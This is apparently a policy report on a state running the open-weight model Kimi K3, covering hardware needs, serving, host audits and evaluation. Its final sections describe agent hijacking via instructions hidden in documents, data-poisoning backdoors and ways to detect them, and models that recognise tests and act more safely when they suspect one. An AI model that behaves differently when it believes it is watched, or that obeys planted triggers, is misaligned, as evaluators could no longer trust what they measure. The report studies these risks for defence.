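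The 4,500 people with questions send 75 requests a second, or 675,000 tokens a second. The AgentX rate would be far too high here, because new documents contain little that the server can reuse. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* measured 3,504 tokens a second per chip on requests of this size, but with an older and smaller model. K2.6 uses about 32 billion weights for each token and K3 uses 104 billion, so we might expect about 1,100 tokens a second per chip from K3. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small provider Umans AI, reports that a server with eight B300s accepts sixteen new 8,000-token prompts at once while writing at 37.7 tokens a second for each user, which works out at about 700 tokens a second per chip. If we assume a round 1,000, answering the questions takes 675 chips.

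Agents use far more. At 50 tokens a second, the median AgentX answer takes 8.9 seconds, and the agent then spends 3.8 seconds using its tools before sending the next request. An agent working continuously at this rate would process 142,460 tokens every 12.7 seconds and occupy 1.8 chips. But about a tenth of the pauses between requests last longer than a minute, often because the agent is waiting for a person, so 1.5 chips per agent seems a fair allowance. Five hundred agents then need 750 chips, more than the other 4,500 people combined.

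That makes 1,425 chips for a steady load, but the load will vary, and an overloaded system can slow down for everyone. The cloud company CoreWeave found that each GB200 chip running K3 handled 149,000 tokens a minute with 16 simultaneous requests but only 64,000 with 32. A margin of 30 percent gives some protection against overload. Another 10 percent covers breakdowns and maintenance, which matter more than they would for ordinary servers because each chip holds a slice of every layer, so when one fails, the whole copy of the model stops. With both allowances, the total is 2,038 chips, or 2,040 in whole servers of eight.

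The weakest assumption is probably the 1,000-token answer. K3 always reasons in writing before it replies, and it defaults to the highest of three effort levels. On a hard question, the reasoning can be many times longer than the answer. Administrators who keep the default may have bought far too few chips, and switching routine questions to the lowest level would be much cheaper than buying more. Software matters about as much. When the cloud company Lambda ran K3 on sixteen B200s in a simple arrangement, the chips handled a total of 1,492 tokens a second, 298 of them output. That is only 93 tokens a second per chip, and each user received a slow nine tokens a second.

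### DeepSeek's published day

We can compare this estimate with one real service of similar size. The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures for one day of running its V3 and R1 models, from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on the 28th. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips, and 278 servers at its peak. DeepSeek itself reported 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. That comes to about 4,950 tokens a second per chip, of which about 1,070 were output.

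DeepSeek therefore handled about five times as many tokens per chip, on older hardware, as we estimated for officials' questions. Some of the difference comes from the model, since V3 and R1 use 37 billion weights per token, about a third as many as K3. The company also served each user more slowly, at around 20 tokens a second, and didn't have to reprocess input it had already handled. Its engineers had also designed the model and the serving system together, and a ministry's contractors won't match that in their first year. A skilled operator could probably run the same government service on several hundred chips.

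DeepSeek's demand was also unusually even, with a peak only 23 percent above its average, whereas a civil service in one time zone does most of its work in eight or nine hours. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for each chip, its chips cost about $87,000 for the day. A ministry pays for its chips at night as well, so if they are busy a quarter of the time on average, each token costs four times the benchmark figure. Work that can wait until the evening, such as summarising archives, can fill the idle hours at little extra cost.

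### Electricity and capital cost

Quilici and colleagues mention that the InferenceX test fleet has over 1,000 chips and runs on about 2 megawatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. The fleet mixes old and new models, so this is only a rough guide. Cooling and electrical losses might add 30 percent, bringing the total to 2.6 kilowatts per chip. We can assume capital costs of $60,000 per chip for servers and networking, and $11 million per megawatt for the building and its power supply. These are round numbers, and a real tender could easily differ from them by a third.

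| What the 5,000 active officials do | Chips in use | Chips with margin and spares | Electricity | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ask questions | 750 | 1,080 | 2.8 MW | $96 million |
| One in ten runs an agent | 1,425 | 2,040 | 5.3 MW | $181 million |
| All run agents | 7,500 | 10,728 | 28 MW | $950 million |

Renting 2,040 B300s all year at SemiAnalysis's retail price of $3 an hour each would cost about $54 million, so a government that expects to use them for more than about four years may do better to buy them. Electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour would cost under $5 million a year, even if the site always drew its full 5.3 megawatts. The site also needs a grid connection. An ordinary industrial site might already have 5 megawatts, but 28 megawatts usually requires a new substation.

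An outside analyst can reverse this calculation and work out a site's maximum number of chips from its power supply. A site with a 20-megawatt connection can power at most about 7,700 modern chips, even if its government claims more. Power lines, transformers and cooling equipment are hard to hide, but they show only the upper limit, because many of the racks may be empty or used for something else.

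### Moonshot runs short

Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity three days after it launched K3. On Sunday 19 July 2026, it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, reserved all its computing power for existing subscribers, and promised to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) quotes the company's statement that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and were approaching the limit of its capacity.

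Moonshot had the weights, the software and the engineers who knew the model best, but it was short of chips. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connects the shortage to China's wider difficulty in obtaining them. The episode shows how little spare capacity a leading Chinese developer had. It doesn't prove that export controls were the cause, because a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm a company anywhere.

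Publishing the weights eased the problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that an open release lets a developer draw on computing capacity that other companies have paid for. Moonshot published the weights as planned, eight days after the suspension, and American cloud firms were soon serving K3 on chips that Moonshot would have struggled to buy. Existing subscribers to Moonshot's own service kept their access in July while new customers had to wait, so a government that relies on the developer's interface may also have to wait if it tries to sign up during a crisis.

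When computing capacity runs short, governments are more likely to ration use of a system without announcing it than to shut the system down. An analyst might notice lower limits on document length, daily quotas, slow answers in mid-morning, or a switch to a smaller model under the same name.

### Which countries have the chips

Computing capacity is far more concentrated than access to models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI attributed about three quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database to the United States and about 15 percent to China. The database covers only a minority of the world's AI chips, and the Chinese share is less certain because China has reasons not to publicize its chips.

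The government service in our example is small on this scale, and most countries could afford it. A service for ten million workers, used in the same way, would need a hundred times as much, or about 204,000 chips, 530 megawatts and $18 billion. A rich country could afford that, but it may find the chips and electricity harder to get than the money.

American law affects the supply of chips almost everywhere, because American companies design most of the best ones. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and a year later it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including most of the Gulf states. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned a rule that would have capped the number of chips most countries could buy. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, but kept its restrictions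 on the newer Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). These controls are separate from the licence order of June 2026, which applied to AI models, so a country could be allowed to buy the chips but not to use the best American model, or the reverse. Because the rules have changed about once a year, a state that intends to buy chips in stages should plan for the possibility that it won't be able to complete the later purchases.

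Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative for a state that can't buy American ones. The Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, so sixteen would hold K3 with about 25 GB to spare on each, if the weights divide as they did in the H200 installation. Like the H100, the 910C has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic. Hyperstack got around this on the H100 by converting each block of weights to a larger format at the moment of use, which slows the computation. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and its CloudMatrix system joins 384 into one fast network, well above the 64 that Moonshot recommends. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a CloudMatrix used about four times as much power as an Nvidia rack of 72 GB200s, for less than twice the computing performance. A country with plenty of power and no access to Nvidia might accept that, but it would still have to persuade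 Huawei to sell when Chinese developers are short of chips themselves.

Even a country with a reliable supplier may have to wait for electricity. Quilici and colleagues call power a critical constraint on data centres and observe that the leading AI companies seem to find money much more easily than power. Chips lose value quickly, so a state that receives them two years before its substation is ready wastes much of their useful life.

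### Does computing capacity decide who gains?

Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, is among those who argue that the number of chips matters more than small differences between models. If two countries have the same model weights and one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many agents. It can also put AI into more firms and offices, let the model reason for longer on hard problems, and run more experiments. On this view, the release of K3 gave every country the same model, but most of the benefit went to countries that already had data centres.

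The usual reply is that tokens keep getting cheaper. According to Quilici and colleagues, a B300 running the Chinese model Qwen3.5 does twelve times as much work per dollar as an H100. Better software also gets more work out of hardware that a state already owns. If the cost falls tenfold, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips will be able to do what the leader does today. Countries also tend to use their first chips for the most valuable work, so the leader's last thousand chips should be worth less than a small country's first thousand.

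Whether cheaper tokens are enough depends on how many tokens people want to use. So far, demand has grown along with supply. In our example, an official who switches from asking questions to running an agent needs 1.5 chips instead of 0.15, which would cancel out a tenfold fall in cost. Many officials are likely to make that switch. Quilici and colleagues report that by April 2026, OpenAI's business customers were spending more on agents than on ChatGPT.

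Some work needs only a limited number of tokens, however many are available. The benefits office described earlier needs fewer than 10,000 drafts a day. If each draft takes 50,000 tokens, six chips running around the clock could write them all, so a single server is enough, and the office is no worse off if a larger country has more data centres. Cheaper tokens would only save it a little money. But when an intelligence service looks for weaknesses in a rival's networks, the rival gets the cheaper tokens too, and a rival with ten times the chips can still make ten times as many attempts.

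## Making the model run as well as its developer runs it

One organisation may serve three times as many people as another with the same weights and chips, or run agents that finish their work while the other's keep failing. The difference comes from inference engineering, the work of turning a weights file into a fast and reliable service. Much of the public evidence about this work concerns Moonshot's Kimi models, because many companies host them and Moonshot compares those hosts with its own service.

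### From a request to an answer

A model takes one long sequence of tokens as input, so the serving software has to convert each conversation into one. Special tokens mark where the instructions, the user's message, a tool's result and the model's reply begin and end. The developer trains the model on one exact arrangement, called the chat template, and small departures from it can ruin the output. Most templates are text forms with gaps to fill, but K3 has a Python program that builds the token sequence directly, and vLLM's developers had to reproduce it in their own software. They also had to ensure that the software treats a special token typed by a user as ordinary text, since otherwise anyone could forge an instruction.

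The operator then chooses the sampling settings. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favors higher-scoring tokens. If one token scores two points more than its only rival, the software picks it 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97 percent of the time at 0.6. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. When users complained of odd benchmark scores from the K2 Thinking model, Moonshot traced many of the cases to wrong settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service whenever that model reasons before answering.

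The operator must also decide how to split the model over its chips. Tensor parallelism, which gives every chip a slice of each layer, is fast for a single user but leaves less room for session memory. In expert parallelism, each chip holds whole experts, and the software sends each token to the chips with the experts it needs. This serves more people, but traffic between the chips can slow them down, and an expert needed by many tokens can overload its chip while other chips sit idle.

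When a model reads a prompt, the chip can process many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed sets the limit. When the model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the limit is how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. If the same chips do both, one official's 300-page document can hold up everyone else's answers. When Umans AI ran K3 on a single server, the longest pause between two tokens was about 22 seconds. Its engineers cut this to 1.26 seconds by changing one setting, so that the server read prompts in pieces and kept writing in between. Larger services use separate chips for reading and writing. With one B300 server for each, Umans handled 64 requests at once, and every answer arrived at 32 tokens a second or more once it had begun.

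Serving software can also reuse its saved results when a new request repeats earlier text. When Umans sent K3 a prompt of 1,047,888 tokens, the first token of the answer took 150.7 seconds to arrive. For a follow-up in the same session, it took 1.96 seconds. K3's design makes this reuse difficult because most of its layers keep a running record that they overwrite with every token. The software can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of that record. The copies are large, so vLLM originally allowed for one every few thousand tokens, and two requests with almost the same text could fail to share any saved work. vLLM (2026) describes how its developers and Moonshot's made it possible to resume from points in between. At K3's release, vLLM still left the feature off by default, so if an operator overlooked that option, the chips would have had to process all the repeated text again.

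A small draft model can speed up a large one by guessing several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on code and 2.6 on creative writing, which is how vLLM roughly tripled the speed for a single user, to 370 tokens a second on sixteen GB300s. When Umans tried a similar draft model with eight agent sessions running at once, total output fell by 27 percent. Its software was checking eight positions to gain 1.2 tokens. Wasted checks do little harm when the chips have spare capacity, but on a busy server they take capacity from other users. A ministry is therefore unlikely to get 370 tokens a second for each user during busy hours.

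Storing numbers with fewer bits saves memory and time. Most of K3's weights already have four bits, but operators can also shrink the session memory. vLLM's installation instructions, *Kimi K2.5*, report that eight-bit session memory raised throughput by 27 percent on AMD chips and left the score on a mathematics test unchanged. But rounding the weights too far can ruin a model. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found seven, all small models at very low precision, that could solve almost no programming problems. They produced text at normal speed, so a monitor that measured only speed would not have detected the fault. For one of the models, Patodiya made new files at the same precision but used sample text to decide which weights to round most carefully. At three levels of precision,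 the score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 problems out of 164.

### Throughput on the same 24 chips

NVIDIA's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* measures the combined effect of several of these techniques. The company's engineers ran Kimi K2.5 on 24 GB200 chips, replayed an hour of long coding sessions, and added the techniques one or two at a time.

| Software | Sessions at once | Tokens a second per chip | Tokens a second per user |
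|---|---|---|---|
| Basic installation | 8 | 1,700 | 105 |
| With a draft model | 24 | 4,000 | 95 |
| Also sends requests to chips that hold their saved work | 24 | 4,400 | 85 |
| Also separates reading from writing and stores saved work off the chips | 32 | 5,400 | 130 |

The full set gave about three times the throughput of the basic installation, and each user's answers also came faster. NVIDIA read these figures off a graph, so they are approximate. The number of sessions also changed between rows, so we can't attribute all of the first increase to the draft model. But the basic installation already used NVIDIA's own optimised software, and a less skilled team could easily do worse. If the same ratio applied to the service for 100,000 officials, a ministry with only the basic installation would need more than 6,000 chips instead of 2,040.

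### Debugging Kimi K2

Poor throughput is easy to measure, but a model that runs at full speed and gives worse answers is harder to diagnose. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an outside engineer ran into this problem when trying to run Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on vLLM. K2 had a reputation for being good at tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a short structured message that names a program, such as a web search, and gives its inputs. The harness then runs the program. One misplaced character can make the message unreadable.

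The engineer used Moonshot's test of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's own service, K2 made 1,286 tool calls, all in a valid format. On the engineer's first run, it made 248, of which 218 were valid. The weights were fine, but the engineer found three faults in how the template and vLLM handled text going into and out of the model.

The most damaging fault was that K2's prompts lacked the tokens at the end that open the model's reply. The template adds these tokens if the software passes it a certain option. As a security precaution, vLLM passes only the options that a template lists by name. K2's template accepted this one through a catch-all for extras instead of listing it, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then ended with the user's words, and K2 continued the text instead of starting a reply. The engineer discovered this by building the prompts separately and sending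 them to a lower-level interface, where most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot fixed the fault by listing the option.

Empty messages caused another fault. When K2 had called a tool earlier in a conversation without writing any text, the history contained an empty string, which vLLM converted to a list with one empty item. K2's template was written for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt, including the brackets. Moonshot changed the template to accept both text and lists.

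vLLM was also discarding usable calls because it read their labels too strictly. K2 should label a call in the form "functions.search:2". If the history contained labels from another system, such as "search:0", K2 sometimes imitated them, and vLLM failed when it looked for the full stop. Moonshot's service had avoided the problem by renaming old labels before K2 read them.

The account gives two results after the fixes, 971 valid calls in the text and 1,007 in a table. With the errors reported for each (316 and 318), the totals are 1,287 and 1,325 attempts, so the results almost certainly come from separate runs. The 1,007 figure is probably the better one to use, because Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* also lists 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 in its results from 15 November 2025. Either way, valid calls had more than quadrupled, but about a quarter of attempts still failed.

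The engineer found that in some of those failures, K2 called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent, and an engineer couldn't have learned from the weights that Moonshot used one. Outsiders have since partly caught up, because vLLM can now restrict K3's tool calls in a similar way with an open-source program called XGrammar. Its developers still warn that K3 occasionally writes a call in a form that the software can't read, so the harness receives an empty list of tool calls.

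### The Vendor Verifier

Moonshot created its tool-call test because users kept reporting that K2's tool calls worked on some hosts and not on others. It has published half of the test's 4,000 requests, so anyone can run a smaller version. Its list of results from November 2025 shows that outsiders can match the developer. Four commercial hosts of the same K2 version made only valid calls, in about the same situations as Moonshot's service. On four others, only 72 or 73 percent of calls were valid. Another host's copy made about half as many calls as Moonshot's.

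Moonshot later found a stark difference between its own service and an outside host on a general benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread. It worried that users would blame the model for the hosts' mistakes. With Kimi K2.6 it therefore released a broader test, which it describes in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts:

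1. A preliminary check that the host enforces the right sampling settings, which it must pass before going further.
2. OCRBench, a five-minute test of whether the model can read text in images.
3. MMMU Pro, which uses varied pictures to check how the host prepares images for the model.
4. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The long answers expose faults in saved work and losses from low precision that short tests miss.
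5. The tool-call test from the earlier verifier.
6. SWE-Bench, in which the model works as an agent on real programming tasks. Moonshot hasn't released its version, because it depends on a special isolated environment.

A full check took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. Even at $3 per chip-hour, the rental price of a B300, the check would cost $720. A state that runs a Kimi model has little excuse for skipping the five public parts, and it should repeat them after every software update.

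### Audits of hosts

Academic and industry researchers have found similar differences with other models. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The six that ran it at lower precision scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on a harder one, but there was no gap on simpler tests. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper gives the widest gap on the harder test as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another.

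Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts charged similar prices for a model but differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some returned an empty answer with a code that means success. Li and colleagues' employer sells a service that chooses between hosts, so it benefits from such findings, but hosts report the same fault themselves. Fireworks, for example, admits in *The Benchmark Gap* that when it launched Kimi K2.5, its overloaded system sent empty replies marked as successful, so customers' software detected no error and didn't try again.

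A host's service can differ from the developer's without performing worse. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, sent DeepSeek V4 Flash twelve prompts asking for a random digit, fifty times each, and compared the frequencies with the official model's probabilities. All six outside hosts differed clearly from the official service, yet all seven services scored between 70 and 75 percent on a graduate-level science test. On long agent tasks, the hosts passed between 37 and 60 percent, and two beat the official service's 54 percent. The worst host passed 83 percent of the shortest tasks and only 14 percent of the longest, but 47 of its 56 failures were time-outs, so slowness may explain more of the failures than altered answers do. The digit test cost about a third of a cent per host and can detect that something has changed, but only realistic tasks can show whether the change matters.

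Developers also make mistakes when serving their own models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The fault stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and made obvious errors in code. The paper introduces a test that repeats a calculation on a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers. More than 98 percent of tokens normally match, and 300 tokens of output are enough to detect a switch to four-bit weights. A state with two separate installations could use the test to check one against the other.

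### The people who do this work

One engineer did most of the K2 debugging, but with help from Moonshot's staff and two vLLM developers. Umans had no briefing from Moonshot before K3's release, but it had the model running that day and open to all its customers within a week, after trying five arrangements of chips and software. Umans doesn't give its headcount, but it describes itself as self-funded and says any "focused team" could do what it did. But it already ran other large models, and it gives much of the credit to vLLM and SGLang, a rival serving program, both of which supported K3 from the first day.

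Writing that software takes far more people. According to a16z's *Investing in Inferact*, vLLM has more than 2,000 contributors and over 50 core developers. The venture capital firm has invested in Inferact, the company that led the K3 work. a16z's *Careers at Inferact* lists the company's staff as 11 to 50 people. Engineers from Moonshot, NVIDIA and AMD also contributed to the K3 release. The work requires people who can program chips at a low level, manage fast networks, and trace a bad answer through the template to its cause.

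A ministry that uses a popular open-weight model can probably manage with five to ten good engineers, since it mainly has to configure, test and repair software that others have written. If it has to write the software for a new kind of model from scratch, it should plan for several dozen. These are rough guesses from a few successful cases, and teams that failed are less likely to have published anything.

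### Running a secret or stolen copy

Before K3's release, Moonshot gave vLLM's developers details of the architecture, a first version of the code to run it and the code for reusing saved work. Approved partners tested the software before the public could download the weights. At vLLM's suggestion, Moonshot also announced K3 eleven days before publishing the weights, so that outside engineers could work on a model that was no longer changing. A state with a licensed copy can ask for similar help in its contract, but a state that stole its copy can't, and it may not know about components such as the Enforcer that the developer runs alongside the model.

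A thief also can't discuss problems in public, because posting about an unreleased model would reveal the theft. Users of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can post reports on Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot publishes its weights. One user reported there that the model produced endless exclamation marks when a prompt exceeded about 14,200 tokens. The user had followed the official instructions and ruled out damaged files and wrong software versions. Hours later, much shorter prompts that had worked before also began to fail, which suggested that the fault built up while the server ran. The user withdrew the report without finding the cause, but the next person with the same symptom can at least see what the user ruled out.

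The disadvantage is smaller if the developer sells the stolen model through an interface, because the thief can buy access and compare the answers with those from its own copy. It is also smaller if the model resembles an open one. The changes vLLM made for K3, for example, work for other models of similar design. A thief would have neither advantage with an unreleased model that has a new architecture. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported in May 2025 that the experts behind SGLang had matched DeepSeek's performance, about two months after DeepSeek released its own figures. Those experts were working openly on a published model. A state working in secret on an unfamiliar design would probably need longer, although capable AI agents may shorten the work.

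### Signs of a badly served model

An ordinary user can see most of these faults, so an analyst who can talk to officials or borrow an account can detect them without access to the servers.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model continues the user's text instead of answering it | The prompt lacks the marker that opens the reply |
| Agents stop without using their tools, or call tools they don't have | The software can't read the calls, or nothing restricts their format |
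| Stray brackets, the word "none" or foreign characters appear in answers | A template fault or a sampling fault |
| Answers break off in the middle | The length limit is too low for a model that reasons at length |
| Long prompts produce one repeated character, and shorter ones later do too | A fault that builds up on the server |
| Replies are empty at busy times, with no error message | An overloaded system reports failures as successes |
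| Everyone's answers freeze when someone submits a long document | Reading and writing compete for the same chips |
| Short questions go well but long tasks fail | Time-outs, low precision or faults in saved work |

A weak model could also produce some of these signs. If the developer sells access to the same model, the analyst can send identical requests to both services, several times each because answers vary by chance. If the developer's service succeeds consistently and the state's doesn't, the state's engineers are more likely at fault than the model.

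## Testing the model and guarding the copy

A model that runs as its developer intended may still be bad at a particular government's work. It may avoid certain subjects, make more mistakes in the national language, or behave differently under conditions nobody has tried. Developers choose which test scores to publish, and few of the tests resemble a ministry's work. A state therefore needs its own people to test the model. It also has to protect its copy against tampering, and against theft if the weights aren't already public.

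### The government assessment of Kimi K3

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights came out.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. As mentioned earlier, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on this test, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on about half the tasks.

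The other test was a simulated company network of about twenty machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times out of ten.

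These are small samples. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and six in ten with a rate as low as 26 percent. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap than the count of completed attacks. A model with a 7 percent success rate would still fail all 41 tasks about 5 percent of the time (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05), so K3's failure on all 41 doesn't prove that it can never succeed.

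The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models than the comparison suggests. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so CAISI concludes only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. K3 would be a second-rate tool for a state's own cyber work, but anyone with enough chips can now use it, and it may be good enough to use against that state's networks.

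A fuller assessment takes more tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model on 70 short tasks, 18 of them suited to a technically minded novice and 8 to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. On these tasks GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated network it was nearly seven months behind. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its setup to get the best out of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking.

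### The national language and sensitive subjects

The same model can behave very differently from one language to another. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A foreign ministry that tested it only in English would have missed the censorship its China analysts would encounter when working in Chinese. Most of the world's languages have no published test of this kind, so a government has to run its own.

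Politics can also affect work that seems unrelated to it. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws 19 percent of the time when its prompts contained nothing sensitive, and 27.2 percent of the time when a prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have caused this by accident, and didn't conclude that anyone had planted the behaviour. R1 is now old, but a state can easily repeat the experiment on a newer model by giving it identical programming tasks for customers in different places and scanning the code for flaws.

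Testing the model on the state's own work needs careful sampling more than advanced technology. The benefits office described earlier could take 400 closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows, half in the majority language and half in a minority language. Suppose the model gets 92 percent of the first group right and 84 percent of the second. The margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200) ≈ 6.3 percentage points

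The model is therefore probably 2 to 14 points worse in the minority language. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many claims. The office should keep these files private, because a developer may train its next model on any test that becomes public.

An agent needs further tests because it acts on what it reads. Someone could hide instructions in a claimant's letter, for example, and the agent might follow them. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to this attack, called agent hijacking, than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Vague instructions are a more ordinary danger. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot itself warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. The testers should include some badly worded requests because officials will write them in practice.

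### Planted triggers

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a subject. The developer could plant one, and so could an outsider who publishes text that ends up in the training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number stayed about the same even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If a document averages a thousand tokens, 250 of them make up about a millionth of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Researchers used to assume that an outsider would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical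 for a large model.

Anthropic, which did the study with UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, notes that the backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour. K3 has about 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and nobody has shown that the same number of documents could make a model of that size sabotage a power station's software. Still, the study suggests that a model's size and huge training set are poor reasons to be confident that it is free of backdoors.

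Ordinary testing can't rule out a backdoor, because the testers would have to find the trigger by chance. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can form about 3.4 quadrillion sequences, which would take over a century to try at a million a second. If 100,000 typical prompts produce nothing strange, we can be fairly sure that fewer than about three in 100,000 similar prompts would do so, but this limit doesn't apply to prompts written by an enemy who knows the trigger.

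Access to the weights makes other methods possible. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. The researchers planted backdoors in a model with 7 billion weights, including one that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. They measured how unusual the model's internal activity was on groups of prompts. Calm questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the normal range, and obsession with other fictional worlds scored about five, though neither would have set off the backdoor. An examiner could use such near misses to work out roughly what the trigger is. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks in the weights themselves for the trigger of a backdoor added by retraining a finished model. Such a backdoor is a realistic worry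 if a contractor has adapted a state's copy.

These methods find backdoors that researchers planted as tests. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that examiners can usually uncover hidden goals today if the model is aware of having them, but that they may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is coming. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in practice by querying the model. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor is undetectable in practice even with full access to the weights.

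A state can therefore reduce the chance of a backdoor but can't rule one out. It should also limit the damage one could do, for instance by having a model from a different developer check code for critical systems and by giving agents only the access their task needs. Closed American models pose the same problem as Chinese ones, since no government can fully inspect them either.

### Models that recognise tests

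Testers also have to worry about whether the model can detect the test. In 96 percent of episodes in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of UK AISI's findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

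Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, a model guessing at random would rate the test as more test-like than the real one half the time. The weakest models did so about 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89 percent of the time. Within each family of closed models, the newest model did best.

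It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39 percent when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the scenarios that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same. But it reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

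Anzen Research, a small auditor, found that K3 almost always detected that it was being tested, and that its rates of misbehaviour differed several-fold between two configurations. Some refusals came from the host's filters rather than the model. A state should therefore test the installation its officials will use, because results from another installation may not apply.

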